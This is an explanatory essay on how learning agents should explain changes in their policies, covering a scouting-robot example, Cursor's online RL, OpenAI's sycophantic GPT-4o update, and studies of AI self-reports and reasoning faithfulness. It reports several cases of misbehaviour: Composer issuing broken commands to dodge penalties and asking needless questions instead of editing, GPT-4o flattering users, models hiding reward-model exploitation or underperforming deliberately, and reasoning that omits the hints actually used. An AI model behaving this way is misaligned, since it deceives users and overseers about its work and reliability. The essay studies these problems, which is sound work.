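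Only the teams whose agents changed between rounds improved significantly over the four rounds, and only in the second kitchen. This held whether the person or the algorithm made the changes. But people found teamwork less fluent with the retrained tree than with the one they edited, and they trusted the retrained tree less than the neural network. The study can't separate the effect of making a change from the effect of any better policy that resulted.

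Editing has its own risks. In the first kitchen, scores with edited trees fell after the first round, then recovered. Paleja and colleagues interpret this as a team working out how to coordinate, but some of the edits may have been bad. Usability ratings for the editor averaged 58, with some above 75 and others below 35. In the second kitchen, people who already knew how decision trees work improved more. A scouting team would need someone with that knowledge, and time between missions for them to edit the tree.

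### Changing the policy less often

A designer can also reduce what the agent has to explain by freezing its policy during a mission and updating it only afterwards. The robot that promised to update its algorithms at the base would have worked this way. Freezing keeps the briefing accurate throughout the mission and ensures that all the behaviour the team sees comes from the same policy. It also gives developers time to check an update, or to train it with a penalty for errors the old policy didn't make, before anyone relies on it.

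The drawback is that the robot can't adapt to something new. Suppose the camera breaks completely on the way to the district where half the buildings have gunmen. Every image is then empty, and a robot with a frozen 10% miss rate calls every building safe. Entering without gear adds 0.5 × 180 = 90 seconds on average, compared with 40 for wearing gear.

Learning during the mission would come too late to help much. The robot starts with counts of one miss and nine detections, so it changes its advice only after the third missed gunman, when its estimated miss rate reaches 4/13, or 31%. By then, a teammate who followed its advice has lost 540 of her 600 seconds to injuries. An early warning about the camera would help the team more, and the robot can give one without changing its policy.

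If the agent updates between missions, the teammate can also decide whether to accept each update. In the study by Solomon and colleagues, one group received every update automatically, and its final agents scored 8.11 on average across the test boards. Another group could reject updates after seeing the old and new policies on the board where their scores differed most, and its final agents averaged 9.77. In this second group, people who then let the agent play for a bonus had better agents than those who chose to play themselves. This pattern is a sign of calibrated trust, and no other group showed it. The two groups also differed in what they saw, so the higher scores can't be attributed to the ability to reject updates alone.

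A designer can prevent some reversals by having the robot change its advice only when the expected saving is large enough, say three seconds per building. In the earlier sequence, the first update passes this test because gear saves five seconds. When the estimate falls to 28%, going back to "safe" would save less than one second, so the robot keeps its new advice and the later miss requires no change. The teammate hears about one change instead of three, and in the meantime she loses less than a second per building.

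But if the freeze lasts longer and the robot saves up ten missions of experience for one large update, its teammate has more to relearn at once and less chance of connecting each change with its cause. None of these studies compared updates during a task with updates between tasks, so the best interval is still a matter of judgement.

### A schedule for the scouting robot

The following schedule applies these ideas to the district where half the buildings hold gunmen. No experiment has tested the schedule as a whole. The robot starts with an estimated miss rate of 10%, and its policy stays fixed during each mission. On the first mission, the camera misses four of the five gunmen it encounters.

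| When | What the robot says | Why then |
|---|---|---|
| Before the mission | "If my camera shows nobody, I will call the building safe. I won't change that rule until we are back." | The teammate has time to learn a rule that will hold all mission |
| At each door | "Safe. 9% chance of injury without gear." | She needs only enough to decide about gear |
| After two missed gunmen | "My camera has missed both gunmen so far. Use your own judgement when it shows nobody." | Waiting for the debriefing could cost her another injury |
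| After the mission | "My camera missed four of five gunmen. Was anything different about those four buildings?" | She can supply a cause that the robot's model leaves out |
| After the update | "I have raised the miss rate from 10% to 33%. In this district, I will now call a building dangerous even when my camera shows nobody." | Her old habit no longer matches the robot's advice |
| At the next few doors where this applies | "Dangerous, under my new rule. 25% chance of injury without gear." | The reminder comes when she is most likely to follow her old habit |

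The warning after two misses needs a threshold, or the robot would interrupt after every error. If the camera really missed only 10% of gunmen, it would miss the first two in 1% of missions, so this result is unusual enough to report. The robot's calculation would still favour "safe" at that point, because two misses raise the estimated miss rate to 3/12, or 25%, which leaves a 20% chance that a gunman is present when the image shows none. But that calculation holds only if the camera works as it did before. A teammate who saw the robot hit its camera on a door frame has good reason to put on gear anyway. If she does so at the two remaining buildings where the camera misses a gunman, she spends 80 seconds there instead of losing 360 to injuries.

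The question in the debriefing comes before the update because the answer could change what the robot learns. If she says all four buildings were dark, a developer can give the robot separate miss rates for dark and well-lit buildings. Without that change, the robot would raise its estimated miss rate for well-lit buildings too.

Before she accepts the update, the robot should show her what it declares for the same empty image under the old and new policies, along with the expected time lost. It should also show her a building where the camera detects a gunman, so she can see that this advice hasn't changed. She could then predict the robot's declaration for a few more buildings, and the robot would use any wrong answer to choose the next example.

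If the team's next mission is in a district where 30% of buildings hold gunmen, the robot can leave the update out of the briefing and keep it in a log, because the update doesn't change its advice there. The robot should mention the update again when the team returns to a district where it does change the advice, even months later, because its human teammate may have gone back to her old habit by then.

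## What changes when the teammate is a language-model agent?

A language model is a neural network that writes text piece by piece. Developers use RL to turn it into an assistant that answers questions or an agent that edits files and runs commands. Its policy chooses the next piece of text based on all the text in its input, including the conversation, any stored instructions and the results of earlier commands.

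OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains a general language model on ideal responses from people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to prompts, several reward signals rate the responses, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals measure whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

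The scouting robot's reward depended on time and injuries, so its teammate's opinion of it didn't affect what it learned. But when users' approval is part of the reward, RL can teach a language model to win their trust without making it more reliable.

### Coding assistants that change within a day

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, retrains some of them on what its users do. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows a suggestion that she can accept with one key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If *p* is the chance that she accepts, a suggestion is worth

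0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

so the model should make one only when *p* is above 25%. If the company changed the rewards to 0.5 and −0.5, the threshold would rise to 50%. The model would then stay silent in places where it used to help, and a programmer might conclude that it no longer understood her code.

Jain reports that a new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, people accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the main difference was that they saw fewer they didn't want. But acceptance is a form of compliance, so we can't tell from these figures whether people became better at rejecting wrong code.

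Composer, Cursor's agent for larger tasks, also learns from its users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours that turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests the new version for regressions and releases it. The agent could therefore change up to 33 times a week. Compared with the old version, the new version's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These averages don't show how compatible the update was with the old version.

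Composer also learned behaviors that its developers didn't want. At first they discarded every training example that contained an invalid command. Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example couldn't lower its reward. At another point it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written.

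To see how such a habit can arise, suppose an edit earns 1 if the programmer keeps it and −1 if she rejects it, while a question earns 0 (these numbers are invented). An edit with a 40% chance of being kept has an expected reward of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so asking a question scores better even if the request was clear. The programmer sees only the question and will probably think her request was ambiguous. If the agent told her it was, she might waste time rewriting it.

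An agent could give a learning explanation such as, "Since the last update, I ask more questions before difficult edits, even when your request is clear." But the developers would have to supply that information. Jackson and colleagues discovered this habit in Composer by monitoring how often it edited code, and then changed the reward.

Announcing 33 updates a week would overwhelm users. A company could instead compare the current version with the one each programmer last used, and notify her only when something relevant to her work had changed by at least a set amount. This would extend the schedule suggested for the scouting robot, which is also untested.

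### New weights, new text or a new product

When a language-model agent starts to behave differently, the cause may be new weights (the numbers that training adjusts), new stored text, or a change to the product around the same model. Each cause needs a different explanation.

| What changed | Example | What the user needs | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The company releases a newly trained version | Answers from the old and new versions to the same requests | Why training caused the difference |
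| Stored memory or instructions | The agent has saved the note "prefers short answers" | The exact text, when it was added and how to remove it | How much the text affects a particular answer |
| Product | A database tool returns dates in a new format | The name of the tool and the tasks that use it | Whether the model handles the new format correctly |

Stored text is the easiest of these to explain because people can read it. A programmer whose agent has started leaving out details could find the stored note about short answers and delete it. If the company told her only that "the model has improved", she might blame the new weights and stop using the agent for tasks it still does well.

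Sometimes nothing has changed. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, gave 15 language models the same tasks five times each and found that the agents often succeeded on one attempt and failed on another. Their measure of consistency for a task is

(2*p* − 1)²,

where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. One that succeeds 60% of the time scores 0.04, and a user who gives it the same task twice has a 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% chance of seeing a success followed by a failure. She could easily mistake this for a harmful update.

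Rewording a request can also change the result. Rabanser and colleagues found that many models were more sensitive to paraphrased instructions than to tool failures or changes in the format of their tools and data. Anyone who wants to know whether an update caused a difference should therefore give the old and new versions of the agent the same identically worded request several times.

### An update that flattered people

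OpenAI's accounts of an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, describe changes to both weights and instructions. The company released the update over two days, April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

Late on Sunday, OpenAI tried to reduce the problem by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model reads with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Within a week, users had worked with a model with new weights, then new instructions, then the old weights again.

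The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The company also saw cases where stored memories made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that they generally did.

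With invented scores for two responses to someone's business plan, the effect could look like this:

| Response | Main reward | Users' rating | Total if ratings count for 10% | Total if ratings count for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest criticism | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Flattery | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

Flattery earns the higher reward when ratings count for more than a third of the total. OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment and says only that each change may have contributed. It doesn't report retraining the model with each change removed in turn, which would have been a stronger test of the cause.

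The tests before release didn't catch the model's sycophancy. Results on OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to release the model. Users' approval was poor evidence because a flattering model can please people while giving them worse advice.

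Suppose half of a user's plans are sound, and the old version of the agent praises 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones. A plan it praises then has a 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10) ≈ 82% chance of being sound. If the new version praises 95% of sound plans and 80% of unsound ones, that chance falls to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.40) ≈ 54%. A user who trusts its praise as much as before will trust many unsound plans.

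OpenAI didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and later said its release notes had contained too little information. After withdrawing the update, it published two accounts within days of each other. The shorter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the model as having been overly flattering and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The May 2 account also covered the new reward signal, the testers' doubts, the missing test, the temporary instructions and the failure to announce the change.

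Software developer Simon Willison had criticized the shorter account as "relatively thin" and welcomed the longer one (Willison, 2025). In a discussion on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, one user asked when people would get a real understanding of how the model differed from day to day. These are individual reactions, so they can't show how users in general responded or whether anyone relied on the model differently.

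Both accounts came too late to help people judge the flattering version while they were using it. On Sunday night, when OpenAI knew enough to change the instructions, it could also have told users, "This version may agree with you too readily, so don't treat its praise as evidence that your plan is good." OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. Those warnings could help with weaknesses its tests detect, but the company didn't know about this one when it released the update.

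The experiments with scouting robots suggest that a specific warning would help more than a promise to improve, but those experiments didn't involve language models. The robot's teammates also found out soon after each decision whether its advice had been right. Someone who asks a chatbot about a career or a relationship may never find out, so a specific warning might help them less.

### Can a language model report what it has learned?

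The scouting robot can compare its old and new estimates of the camera's miss rate, but a language model has no list of estimates to compare. It describes itself using the same weights that training has changed, usually without access to its earlier version.

Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, tested whether a small model could name a rule it had learned. Agarwal trained the model to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar, but the training prompts never mentioned the ban. One version learned by imitating recipes that used substitute ingredients. Another learned by RL, with a higher reward for leaving out more of the five. Each version then answered questions about 100 new dishes.

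| | Untrained | Imitation | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishes for which it chose none of the five ingredients | 4% | 89.7% | 91.7% |
| Banned ingredients it named as ones it would avoid, per dish | 0.48 of 5 | 0.16 of 5 | 0.07 of 5 |
| Dishes for which it said a chef would use at least one | 93% | 35.7% | 13.7% |

The RL version followed the ban for most dishes but named only about seven of a possible 500 banned ingredients across 100 dishes. It also became much less likely to mention these ingredients when asked what a professional chef would use. Agarwal argues that the reward taught the model to avoid the ingredients' names in any context. A model that has learned not to use a word may also have trouble telling people that it avoids that word.

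The untrained model had no ban to report and used at least one of the ingredients in nearly every dish, so its higher score for naming ingredients doesn't mean it was better at describing its own behavior. Adding 20 examples of the correct self-description to the imitation training didn't help.

Agarwal argues that the model can still predict its own behaviour, because it was 87.8% accurate when stating which ingredients it would use. Always guessing the model's usual choice for each ingredient would be 77.4% accurate. But in that test the model left out garlic in only 19% of dishes, whereas the two trained versions left out all five ingredients in about 90%, so the tested model doesn't seem to have learned the ban. The study is a preprint, and it covers only one small model, so larger models may behave differently.

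Training can make models better at reporting their own habits. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of versions of a model, each with a known habit, such as adding errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to make each version describe its own habit. On habits the adapter hadn't seen, it raised the rate of correct descriptions from less than 10% to 37.7% for the smallest of the three models compared and 77.3% for the largest.

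The researchers also tried the adapter on a model that others had trained to exploit the biases of a reward model (a program that scores responses during RL) and to hide this. With the adapter, the model admitted to 16 of its 52 habits, compared with two without it. But the model never said that it was trying to get high scores, which was the goal behind those habits.

False reports are another problem. In a test for models that deliberately underperform, the adapter reported this habit in 33.0% of responses from two models that had it and 15.8% of responses from comparable models that didn't. If one model in ten had the habit, a single report of it would be correct only

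(0.1 × 0.33) / (0.1 × 0.33 + 0.9 × 0.158) ≈ 19% of the time.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, developed another adapter that detected all seven hidden behaviours in their tests, with roughly half the earlier adapter's rate of false reports. The new adapter requires the model's training data, so it is more useful to developers than to someone who works with the finished agent.

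An accurate self-description may still reveal little about a particular model. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) trained models to predict their own behaviour, and their self-reports became more accurate on one test. Predictions based only on the average behaviour of other models also became more accurate, because the training had made each model more typical. An assistant that says, "I try to give balanced answers," could be right without having any special knowledge of itself. A user also couldn't learn from that statement what had changed since last week.

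Having someone or something else compare a model's answers from before and after an update avoids relying on the model's knowledge of itself. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) used this method to create reference answers for a study of self-reports. It had another language model compare responses from before and after training and describe the changes. That second model was instructed to focus on recurring tendencies and to separate changes in the wording of refusals from more substantial ones. A company could base its update notices on the same kind of comparison, even if the notices were written in the agent's first person.

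### Does written reasoning explain an answer?

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps may leave out what determined the answer, even though they look like a behaviour explanation.

Researchers often use hints to test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful. They ask a question with a hint that points to a particular answer, then check whether the model follows the hint and whether its reasoning mentions it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes tests by Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and Chen and colleagues in 2025 in which models frequently used a hint without mentioning it. The paper also cites evidence that reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem.

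What a user learns also depends on which part of the output she sees. *Lie to Me* (2026) checked the reasoning and the final answer separately for mentions of the hint.

| Model | Mentioned the hint in its reasoning | Mentioned it in its answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

These three models had the most extreme gaps, and a user who read only their answers would almost never learn that a hint had played a part. Across the whole study, the measured rate of faithful reasoning also depended on the grading method. One automated grader judged 69.7% of the reasoning faithful, and another judged 82.6%. They disagreed most about hints that tested sycophancy, where their rates differed by 43 percentage points, so it is especially hard to say how often models admit to agreeing with someone just to please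 them.

A model may also settle on an answer before it finishes its written reasoning. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared signs of an answer inside nine models with the text they produced on seven sets of problems. The most common mismatch was that a model kept reasoning in writing after it had apparently settled on its answer. If a coding agent did this, a programmer might think it had compared three designs before choosing one, when it had chosen before writing the comparison. Writing the reasoning can still improve accuracy, but the text would be a poor record of how the agent decided. The internal signs are only estimates, and all nine models were small or moderate in size.

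Even faithful reasoning wouldn't explain how an agent's behavior had changed through learning. Composer could accurately state in its reasoning that it would ask a question because a proposed edit was risky. The programmer would also need to know that Composer now asks such questions more often, and that its rewards encouraged this.

### Measured reliability and stated confidence

An agent can rate its confidence after finishing a task, but people need to know whether that rating is meaningful. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their own confidence and compared the ratings with their results. Recent models' average confidence was closer to their actual success rate than that of earlier models. But on one of the two sets of tasks, recent models weren't noticeably better at rating their confidence higher when they had succeeded than when they had failed.

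The difference matters when a coding agent changes. In the invented example below, a programmer gives the agent equal numbers of three kinds of task.

| Task | Old version's success rate | New version's success rate | New version's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a failing test | 70% | 90% | 85% |
| Rename a function in several files | 90% | 95% | 85% |
| Change the structure of a database | 90% | 70% | 85% |

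The new version succeeds 85% of the time on average, so its confidence is correct overall, but that confidence doesn't reflect that database changes have become less reliable. The programmer can see from the measured success rates that she should check those changes more carefully and can rely on the agent more for failing tests.

Rabanser and colleagues warn that stated confidence can mislead users. They leave for future research whether showing people measured reliability would calibrate their trust better. The benefits of the scouting robot's confidence figures can't settle this question, because they depended on a second sensor, and a language model may have no comparable check on its own mistakes.

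Measured reliability also applies only to the version and conditions that developers tested. Rabanser and colleagues used 191 tasks, so five attempts at each take 955 runs per model. Testing 33 versions a week this way would take more than 31,000 runs, even without rephrased instructions or simulated tool failures. A company could run a small set of tests on every update and reserve the full set for versions it keeps unchanged for several weeks. Teams could use those versions for work that takes effect without review, where an unexpected failure would do the most harm.
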